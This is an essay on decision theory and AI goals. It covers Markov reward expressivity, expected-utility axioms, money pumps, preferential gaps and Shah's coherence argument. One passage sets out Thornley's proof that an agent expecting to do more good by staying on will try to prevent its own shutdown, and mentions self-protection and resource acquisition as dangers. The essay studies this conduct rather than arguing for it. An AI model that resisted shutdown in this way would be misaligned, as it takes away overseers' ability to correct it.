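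One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. In the heated room, with a perfect sensor, the task would be "heat in one condition and wait in the other, whichever way round". Suppose that some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. One of them heats when the room is cold and the other waits, so heating and waiting must be equally good in a cold room. By the same argument, they are equally good in a warm room. But then always heating and always waiting are also optimal, and the task excludes both. No reward can therefore make only the acceptable policies optimal, because the task depends on how the two choices relate to each other and a reward applies to each choice separately.

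Abel and colleagues also checked whether such cases are rare. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The designer has to know the environment, however, because a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

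How serious these limits are depends on what counts as part of the goal. In another of the 2021 examples, the designer prefers one policy to a second that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) points out that the two policies produce identical distributions of experience, and its assumptions rule out a preference between them. That seems a fair reply if goals concern what happens. But a structural agent, which cares about its decision rule as such, could have this preference.

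The example with two acceptable policies can be handled differently, by enlarging the state. If the state of the room also recorded what the controller last did in the other condition, a Markov reward could favour doing something different now. Reward machines make this idea systematic. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), they hold just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one. A machine for a mining task, for example, gives a reward of 1 if the agent collected gold earlier and 1.1 if it collected platinum. The limit that Abel and colleagues found therefore depends on the choice of states, and the modeller can often remove it by accepting a larger problem. Restoring the Markov form is useful in practice because standard learning algorithms rely on it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) makes the related point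 that the history of rewards has more to do with what they make easy to compute than with what they can express.

Extra memory does not help with every goal. Suppose a landlord wants at least a 95% probability that the room will be warm tomorrow morning. This requirement applies to the whole distribution of trajectories that a policy produces, so no single trajectory can meet or fail it. A policy with a 96% chance passes, one with a 94% chance fails, and going from 96% to 99% gains nothing. The expected value of a utility function over trajectories cannot rank policies this way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) examines other goals that are hard to express in the usual format, including some that involve attitudes to risk.

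In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of sequences of actions and observations. The ordering compares distributions without assigning them numerical values. A hungry rat in a maze prefers distributions that make food likely, but when thirsty it prefers those that make water likely. The goal also determines which differences the agent can ignore. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish routes that pass a café from those that don't.

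## When do preferences amount to maximising expected utility?

Amir and colleagues' preference orderings contain no numbers, whereas the heater controller chooses by the average of a number. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when the two descriptions agree. If an agent's preferences satisfy four conditions, called axioms, there is a utility function whose average ranks the agent's options just as the agent does. An agent that violates any of the axioms has no such function.

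### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The notation $A \succsim B$ means that the agent likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it likes $A$ more, and $A \sim B$ means that it is indifferent. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
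|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | The comparisons form a consistent ranking |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for $0<p<1$ | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides changes nothing |
| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $B \sim pA + (1-p)C$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between |

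The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries,

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_o A(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o B(o)\,u(o),$$

where $A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ under $A$. The proof constructs the utilities from the preferences, so an agent can satisfy the theorem without calculating anything.

The construction uses points of indifference to assign utilities. Suppose the owner of the heated room is considering a single step, and let a warm room without heating have utility 1 and a cold room without heating have utility 0. If the owner is indifferent between a warm room with heating and a lottery with a 60% chance of the first outcome and a 40% chance of the second, the warm room with heating has utility $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$. A room that stays cold despite heating is worse than all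 three, and its utility $u$ can be found in the same way. If the owner is indifferent between a cold room without heating and a lottery with a 2/7 chance of a warm room without heating and a 5/7 chance of a cold room with heating, then $0 = \frac{2}{7} + \frac{5}{7}u$, which gives $u = -0.4$. These are the controller's original utilities, which give 1 for warmth and subtract 0.4 for heating.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.4, 1 and −0.6, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same. Utilities are thus unique only up to scale and origin, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It makes sense to say that the drawback of heating, for the owner, is 40% as large as the difference between free warmth and cold, but not that one outcome is twice as good as another, or that one person gains more utility than another. Stretching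 the scale unevenly changes some comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin flip between utilities of 2 and 4 and another between 0 and 5. The first is better, because it averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but reverses the comparison.

Independence is the axiom that ordinary preferences most often violate. It seems harmless when it requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a person who violates it by preferring a certain \$1 million to a one-in-two chance of \$3 million, but a one-in-three chance of \$3 million to a two-in-three chance of \$1 million. The second pair is the first pair with each option reduced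 to a two-thirds chance. If \$0 has a utility of 0, the first preference requires $u(\$1\text{m}) > \frac{1}{2}u(\$3\text{m})$ and the second requires the opposite. The economist Maurice Allais used similar choices to challenge the axiom in the 1950s, and philosophers still disagree about whether they are irrational.

The landlord who wants at least a 95% chance of a warm room, and nothing more, violates Independence too. The landlord prefers a 96% chance to a 94% chance, but mixing each half-and-half with certain warmth raises the chances to 98% and 97%, which the landlord finds equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that goals of this general kind, which maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a threshold, can violate Continuity as well. Melvin Hausner dropped Continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities that are lists of numbers. The agent compares these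 lists entry by entry, as in a dictionary, so no gain in a later entry makes up for a loss in an earlier one.

### What counts as an outcome, and where probabilities come from

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries at a single moment, not how an agent should carry out a plan over time. It also leaves the modeller to decide which outcomes to distinguish. Suppose somebody prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences violate Transitivity if staying at home is the same outcome in both comparisons. But staying at home may feel cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, and if "at home" and "at home, as a coward" are different outcomes, the cycle disappears. Without limits on such redescription, any choices could satisfy the axioms. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it can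 be rational to prefer one to the other. This limit seems sensible, but applying the axioms then requires a view about what it is reasonable to care about.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences in 1954. In Savage's theory, a state is a way the world might be that the agent cannot influence, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If an agent's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's axioms, the ranking determines a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and origin. The probabilities are inferred from preferences between bets. An agent that would rather win a prize if the window is open than win the same prize if it is shut must think the window is more likely to be open.

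Savage's method requires the modeller to distinguish acts, states and outcomes. Suppose the heater controller treated "warm at the next step" and "cold at the next step" as states. Waiting would then be better in both, since it avoids the 0.4 penalty for heating, and the controller would never heat. This is a mistake because heating affects which of the two occurs. Suitable states would describe things like whether the heater works. The method also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including impossible ones, such as an act that yields a warm, unheated room even when the window is open in midwinter.

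The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided this separation in the 1960s by attaching both probability and utility to propositions. "The controller heats" and "the room is warm" are both propositions, and the agent can rank either as good or bad news. If $X$ can come true in the mutually exclusive ways $X_1, \ldots, X_n$, its utility is

$$u(X) = \sum_i P(X_i \mid X)\,u(X_i).$$

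Heating is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-0.4) = 0.5$, as before, and the theory needs no impossible acts. Evidential decision theory is also based on probabilities conditional on the agent's own act.

The disadvantage is that preferences no longer determine the probabilities. If utilities have an upper or lower limit, several pairs of probability and utility functions fit the same ranking. One remedy is to ask the agent separately which propositions it thinks more likely. Steele and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this likelihood ordering determines a unique probability function if every proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

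### From utility to a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis goes further than any of these theorems, stating that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences make this true. Their outcomes are finite histories, so the four axioms give a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$. The reward for a new step can always be defined as the change that step makes to $u$. But this reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so it need not be Markov. A fifth axiom ensures that a Markov reward exists.

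Let $t$ be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let $t \cdot A$ be a lottery over histories that starts with $t$ and continues as in $A$. The axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each step such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$w\,(t \cdot A) + (1-w)\,B \;\sim\; w\,(t \cdot B) + (1-w)\,A, \qquad \text{where } w = \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

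If $\gamma(t)=1$, both sides are coin flips between $A$ and $B$, and the agent is indifferent to which has the extra step $t$ in front. In general, the axiom means that putting $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference in their values by $\gamma(t)$.

The derivation is short. Let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of the single step $t$. Taking the utility of both sides and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives

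$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A).$$

Applying this repeatedly expresses the utility of a history as a discounted sum of rewards, $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3) + \cdots$. Conversely, any preferences that such a sum represents satisfy all five axioms. The preferences also determine the discounting. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives the usual discounted sum, $\gamma = 1$ gives an undiscounted sum, and a step with $\gamma = 0$ makes everything after it irrelevant.

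A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose someone prefers pasta the day after pizza, and pizza the day after pasta. The equation implies that if pizza is at least as good as pasta on its own, it is at least as good after any previous dinner, including pizza. So no reward for single dinners can express this preference. Adding yesterday's dinner to the state makes this possible, just as expanding the state did for the tasks in the previous section that no Markov reward expresses.

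Some risk-averse preferences violate Independence, so no utility function over histories can represent them, however much the state records. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. It values a gamble at the average total minus four times the variance, so its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, which makes the total always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute such cases to the fifth axiom and recommend a richer state. A richer state does allow a Markov reward to produce this policy, but the preference also violates Independence. The agent prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, yet it values an even chance of 2 or 1 at only 0.5 (an average of 1.5 minus four times a variance of 0.25), which is less than a certain 1.

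### Money pumps

The most common argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar when they cannot taste the difference. They cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but they can taste the difference between one and three, and prefer three. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

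In the standard version of the argument, the drinker starts with one lump and trades it for three, then for two, and then pays a penny to get one lump back. But a drinker who knows about all the offers can avoid losing the penny. The drinker would accept the last trade once it was offered, so accepting the second trade leads to one lump minus a penny. The drinker prefers three lumps to that, so they stop after the first trade.

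This foresight does not protect the drinker against a different sequence of offers. The drinker again has one lump and knows that up to three offers will follow, and that the offers stop once the drinker accepts one.

| Offer | If the drinker accepts | If the drinker refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | One lump, minus a penny | The second offer, which leads to two lumps |
| Second | Two lumps | The third offer, which leads to three lumps |
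| Third | Three lumps | One lump |

Reasoning backwards from the last row, the drinker would accept the third offer, since three lumps are better than one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would accept it too. This makes the first offer a choice between two lumps and one lump minus a penny. If the penny is small enough, the drinker pays it, even though they could have kept the same cup for free by refusing every offer.

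The argument assumes what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, and not on offers the agent has already refused. He also holds that it does not matter whether anyone will ever meet such an exploiter, because rationality should not depend on luck. The chance of meeting one does matter, however, for predicting what an agent will be like. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which possible losses would change an agent's preferences. The agent must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss, care about that loss, and be able to alter its own preferences. The resulting pressure towards consistency might often be too weak to matter.

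### The dispute over completeness

The coffee argument rules out cycles, but the theorem requires much more than acyclic preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that Completeness is the weak point. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) criticises the claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems show any agent risks choosing dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. (A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.) The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict its beliefs, not its preferences. Under the complete class theorem, undominated policies maximise expected utility, but the theorem assumes complete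 and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness, so a failure of Completeness would affect them all.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which are easy to confuse with indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of \$10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. Most philosophers understand preferences as judgements that explain choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that view, a person can have a gap and still choose. If preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, there may seem to be no room for a gap, since the person must choose something. A common way to model gaps is to give the agent a set of utility functions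 and say that it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher utility under every function in the set.

A simple money pump for gaps offers the owner of the egg a swap for the album, and then a swap of the album for the egg minus \$1. Each swap is permissible, so the owner might end up a dollar poorer, but nothing forces this. Gustafsson therefore constructed a version that does. In terms of the egg and the album, the owner knows that four offers are coming, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

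1. Keep the egg and pay \$1.
2. Keep the egg and pay \$2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay \$1.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to paying \$1 for the album, and could not lead to anything the owner prefers to a free album, so the owner would accept the third offer as a precaution. The second offer is then a choice between the album and the egg minus \$2, and the owner might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to the egg minus \$2, and could not lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg minus \$1. So the owner accepts the first offer, paying \$1 to keep an egg they could have kept for free.

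Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. An owner who has refused a free album will not later pay \$1 for it, and an owner who has refused to pay \$1 for the egg will not pay \$2. The owner can then refuse safely and ends up with the egg or the album for free. Thornley proves that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, it can follow this policy without ever acting against a preference.

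The policy violates decision-tree separability, because it makes refused offers relevant to later choices. Gustafsson regards such offers as sunk costs. This is persuasive when the agent has a preference between the remaining options. But in a preferential gap, the agent has to choose on some other basis, and it is hard to see what is wrong with using its past choices. The reply seems strong when the aim is to predict what capable agents will be like, since a designer could build the policy into them.

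In a reply to Thornley, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the title. Shah argued that all theorems have assumptions, and that it is easy to prove that if nobody can pump money from an agent, the agent must avoid cycles. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that avoiding cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. They agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

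### Can an agent keep its gaps?

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the practical problem of designing an artificial agent that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Thornley's proof that, under assumptions including transitivity and a weakened form of Independence, an agent that expects to do more good by staying on will try to prevent its shutdown. An agent with no preference between being shut down and continuing might not try to prevent it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for gaps, and for utilities that violate Continuity.

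*Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such an agent has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a trade. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. If the pair has mushroom, John vetoes a trade for anchovy. If it has anchovy, David vetoes a trade for pepperoni. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Both would gain from a contract to give up some of these vetoes at random, with probabilities chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni more often and mushroom less. Such a contract fills in the pair's missing preferences.

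Thornley replies that the pair could get the same benefit by evaluating whole sequences of trades. Under his Caprice Rule, an agent rejects any sequence if another is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to one. It chooses freely among the rest. The pair would then accept anchovy, planning to trade it for pepperoni. Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which trades will come. This objection is weaker if the agent can assign probabilities to future trades. Suppose John gives pepperoni a utility of 2, mushroom 1 and anchovy 0. If the chance of a later pepperoni offer is at least one half, accepting anchovy with that plan is worth at least 1 to John, and David also gains, so keeping mushroom is dominated. If the chance is lower, John and David disagree about the plan, and the gap remains but causes no clear loss.

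In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops this approach into a general rule. The agent compares complete plans, which specify an action for every contingency, and rules out any plan that another available plan dominates. It may follow any of the remaining plans, as long as it does not later switch to something worse than it could have had. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids dominated plans even under uncertainty.

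A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just completes the agent's preferences at the first step, since the agent acts consistently once it has picked a plan. This is partly right, because in any one finite decision problem, a plan that no other plan or random mixture of plans dominates is also the best plan for some weighted average of the agent's utility functions. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that for agents that encounter options they had not foreseen, there are always some sets of options over which they never complete their preferences. An observer who sees the mule choose only once cannot tell whether it prefers hay or cannot compare the two. Repeated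 trials, with slightly more hay or water each time, might reveal the difference.

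## Does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

Repeated trials with hay and water can reveal a mule's preferences only if the observer assumes that the mule cares about hay and water. If utility may depend on any detail of what an agent sees and does, then every behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used this fact against the common argument that a superintelligent system would avoid dominated strategies, would therefore maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways, for example by protecting itself and acquiring resources.

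### Shah's construction

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives a definite action $\pi(h)$ for every history $h$, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Let the utility of a trajectory be the sum of $U$ over its $N$ steps. No trajectory can score more than $N$, and $\pi$ scores exactly $N$ however the environment behaves. So $\pi$ is optimal, and any policy that has some chance of departing from it does worse on average. In the heated room, the policy of heating only after a "warm" reading is the worst of the four under the owner's utility function. Under the utility function built from that policy, it gets a perfect score and the policy the owner ranks highest gets 0.

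Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. Its utility function assigns 1 to each twitch, and it always twitches, so it is a perfect utility maximiser, but it does not try to twitch as much as possible. Suppose its battery lasts ten steps, and it could spend one step plugging itself in to get another ten. Plugging in at the tenth step would allow 19 twitches, while the robot that only twitches stops at 10. The construction therefore depends on Shah's assumption that a run cannot end early. A commenter on the post fixed this by assigning zero utility to everything after the first departure from the policy. Plugging in at the tenth step then scores 9, compared with 10 for twitching until the battery runs out.

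If a policy chooses at random, a utility function that assigns 1 to every action the policy might take makes it optimal, but other policies are equally good. An agent with full memory never gains by choosing at random, so no utility function over trajectories can make such a policy uniquely optimal.

The bare statement "this system maximises expected utility" is therefore compatible with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what the system will do. The robot need not contain or use the function $U$. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because it constrains an agent's preferences between lotteries. But an observer who watches one run in a known, deterministic world learns only that the agent chose that history over the others, and any ranking with that history at the top explains the choice.

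The construction also leaves open whether advanced AI systems will have goals. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and expects a system with an explicitly written utility function to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But these are claims about what people build, and they don't follow from the theorems. Intelligence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness either, since a machine could contain an excellent model of the future that has no effect on its twitching.

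### When the description is worth using

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. Any system can be described as a utility maximiser, but for most systems this is a poor way to predict what they do. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" again and again. A program that models the whole world, compares the consequences of each possible movement and selects the twitch would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, however, it is far quicker to predict a move by asking what would help it win than by working through the source code by hand. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling the system as a utility maximiser, and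 that it seems goal-directed to an observer if modelling the system this way is the observer's best way of predicting it.

Shah replied that many people's best model of a laptop is that it wants something, but they shouldn't conclude that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer. It doesn't apply to the version based on program length, but that version depends on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes all program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed the length of a program that prints "twitch". Surprisingly, the program-length version also implies that the one-step heater controller's behaviour in that room is not goal-directed, even though the controller computes expected utilities, because "heat after 'cold', wait after 'warm'" predicts its behaviour perfectly.

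A simpler proposal is to penalise complicated utility functions. This deals with another of Shah's examples, an agent that follows a table of actions drawn at random for every possible history. With two readings and two actions, a table for 100 steps needs about $10^{60}$ entries, and its utility function is just as complicated. But the penalty doesn't exclude the twitching robot, whose utility function ("1 for each twitch") is very simple. The construction produces a utility function about as complicated as the policy, whether or not the agent has a goal. Fernandez's test handles the robot better because it compares the utility description with one that doesn't mention utility.

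Another option is to restrict what utility can depend on. A commenter on an essay by Richard Ngo suggested grouping trajectories together unless the difference between them is likely to matter to some optimisation process in our world, such as evolution or a human designer. The exact pattern of a robot's irregular twitching is unlikely to matter to any such process, so no utility function on the groups would favour one such pattern alone. This makes the claim substantive, but its substance depends on a judgement about what matters to designers and evolution.

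### Choices under different rules

Shah's construction uses a complete policy, which already specifies what the system would do in histories that never occur. In a later exchange, Shah conceded that expected-utility maximisation is not vacuous if an observer knows a system's full counterfactual behaviour. For this knowledge to add anything to the policy, it must cover what the system would do if its actions had different consequences.

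A variant of the heated room illustrates the difference. Suppose the controller knows how the room works, its actions have deterministic results, and an outcome consists only of the action and the next temperature.

| How the room works | Result of heating | Result of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heater works normally | warm | cold | heat |
| The heater is wired backwards | cold | warm | heat |
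| The room is always warm | warm | warm | wait |
| The room is always cold | cold | cold | wait |

If these choices express strict preferences, they form a cycle. The controller prefers heating with warmth to waiting with cold, waiting with cold to heating with cold, heating with cold to waiting with warmth, and waiting with warmth to heating with warmth. No utility function on these four outcomes fits all of these preferences, although either choice in any single row, taken alone, would fit some utility function.

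The test is still weak, because it excludes only two of the sixteen possible patterns of choice (this one and its exact reverse). A controller that always heats passes because its utility can depend on the action itself. If utility may depend only on temperature, and warm is better than cold, the controller must heat in the normal room and wait in the backwards one, which leaves four patterns.

Even this cycle disappears if the outcomes are described in more detail, as the one between home, Rome and mountaineering did. An agent that knows the heater is backwards has a different memory from one that knows it works. If that memory counts as part of the outcome, no outcome appears in two rows. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo argues that this happens with all real choices, since an agent never returns to quite the same state.

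Defining utility only over simple features of single states, such as location and money, would imply that a traveller who pays \$150 to go round in a circle has wasted the money, but it would also exclude reasonable goals about whole trajectories, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. Even with this restriction, an agent that finds all outcomes equally good may do anything. An agent in an uncertain world also acts on its beliefs, and a sufficiently strange prior can justify any finite series of actions. Ngo later lost confidence in the essay's definitions of preferences over states and over trajectories, but stood by its main conclusion. The objections here don't depend much on the exact definitions.

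### Does inconsistency push agents towards goals?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas forecasts concern what is likely. Even if every behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, some behaviours can be more likely than others. Grace also argues that a system isn't consistent just because an observer can make sense of its behaviour, since consistency depends on the preferences and beliefs the system actually has.

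Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to a \$7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 and gets no more than the \$5 membership offered. An observer could suppose the program likes agreeing to things. But if it actually prefers better memberships and lower costs, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace compares this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off eventually.

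Grace expects such corrections to produce goal-directed behaviour more often than not. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on about twelve. It then wastes less and still pursues roughly what it pursued before. It is much less likely to acquire a taste for one exact sequence of trades, or a desire unrelated to the balls. This is plausible, but Grace offers it as a guess, and humans still violate Independence in Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

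In the discussion of Grace's essay, Shah and Grace mostly agreed. Grace distinguished having weak goals (some drive towards something, at least sometimes) from having strong goals (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah accepted that inconsistency could push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones, and had meant to deny only that intelligence by itself implies weak goals. A system with no preferences at all, like the twitching robot, would have no such internal pressure.

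In later comments on Shah's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly divided the argument for dangerous goals into two parts, one showing that outcomes matter to the agent and one showing what follows if they do. He argued that theorems about consistency contribute only to the second part. An agent that wants to act at random without planning, for example, can satisfy that desire perfectly without acquiring any resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings Shah had criticised, replied on the same post that evolution and most reinforcement learning select strategies by their later outcomes, and so select against those that lead back to where they started. Byrnes accepts this as a legitimate way to supply the first part, but considers it a claim about training rather than a consequence of the theorems.

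Byrnes illustrates the gap with a pretend stock market for high-school students who don't care about finishing with money and would rather make prices show their favourite silly numbers, so they leave easy profits untaken. Another commenter answered that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to others. This works if at least a few students want profits and running out of money removes the rest. In *Foom and Doom 2: Technical Alignment Is Hard*, Byrnes suggests that many of Yudkowsky's other conclusions stem from the expectation that superintelligent AI will behave like a pure consequentialist, caring only about outcomes. A commenter there doubts that Yudkowsky holds so strong a view.

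Ngo makes a different objection to Grace's argument, that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a consistent utility maximiser. Grace appeals to internal preferences but, when pressed for a definition, describes them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of a character in a computer game. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would still be a great advance. Ngo accepted that use, which resembles how economists use utilities, but did not think health points would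 help with design. This distinction seems right to me, because utility can summarise choices well without describing the mechanism that produces them.

Adam Shimi hopes to narrow the gap by using assumptions about cognition to restrict which utility functions count. Ngo doubts this will be easy, because early AI researchers tried to translate internal concepts into mathematics and failed badly.

### Inferring a goal and a planner together

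People routinely infer one another's goals from behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to automate this. The usual methods assume that the person being observed acts optimally or nearly optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is.

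They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows the environment and the entire policy, so more observation cannot help. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces $\pi$. The heater controller's policy, for example, fits all of these pairs:

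| Planner | Reward function | What the controller would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Warmth minus the cost of heating | It wants a warm room and plans well |
| Picks the worst action | The cost of heating minus warmth | It wants a cold room and plans as badly as possible |
| Follows the rule whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the rule, otherwise 0 | It wants to follow the rule |

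The reward function in the last row is Shah's construction again. The ambiguity matters when building a machine to help people get what they want, because whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, in which the agent wants nothing or wants to follow the policy. If those instructions take 50 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,050 bits, so degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest.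 Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Counting running time as well as program length makes little difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Kokotajlo objected that a complex pair might still be the simplest way to generate a complex policy, particularly if human behaviour does come from goals and biases. By the same reasoning, he added, simplicity could not separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions. This objection weakens the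 conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only with informal arguments, but it does not affect the result about opposite goals.

Choosing between the pairs therefore requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A common one is that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. This rules out the planner that always picks the worst action, but it leads the observer to mistake systematic errors for preferences. For example, a smoker who tries and fails to quit every year would appear to want to smoke. Watching the agent in enough different environments determines its reward function up to scale and origin if the observer can assume perfect rationality, but no number of environments is enough without some assumption about the planner.

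Evidence about the agent's internal workings can also help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet at poker with a full house. She might want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithms that produce it differ. An observer who read the algorithm could tell which goal she had, provided that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability.

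### Making the claim testable

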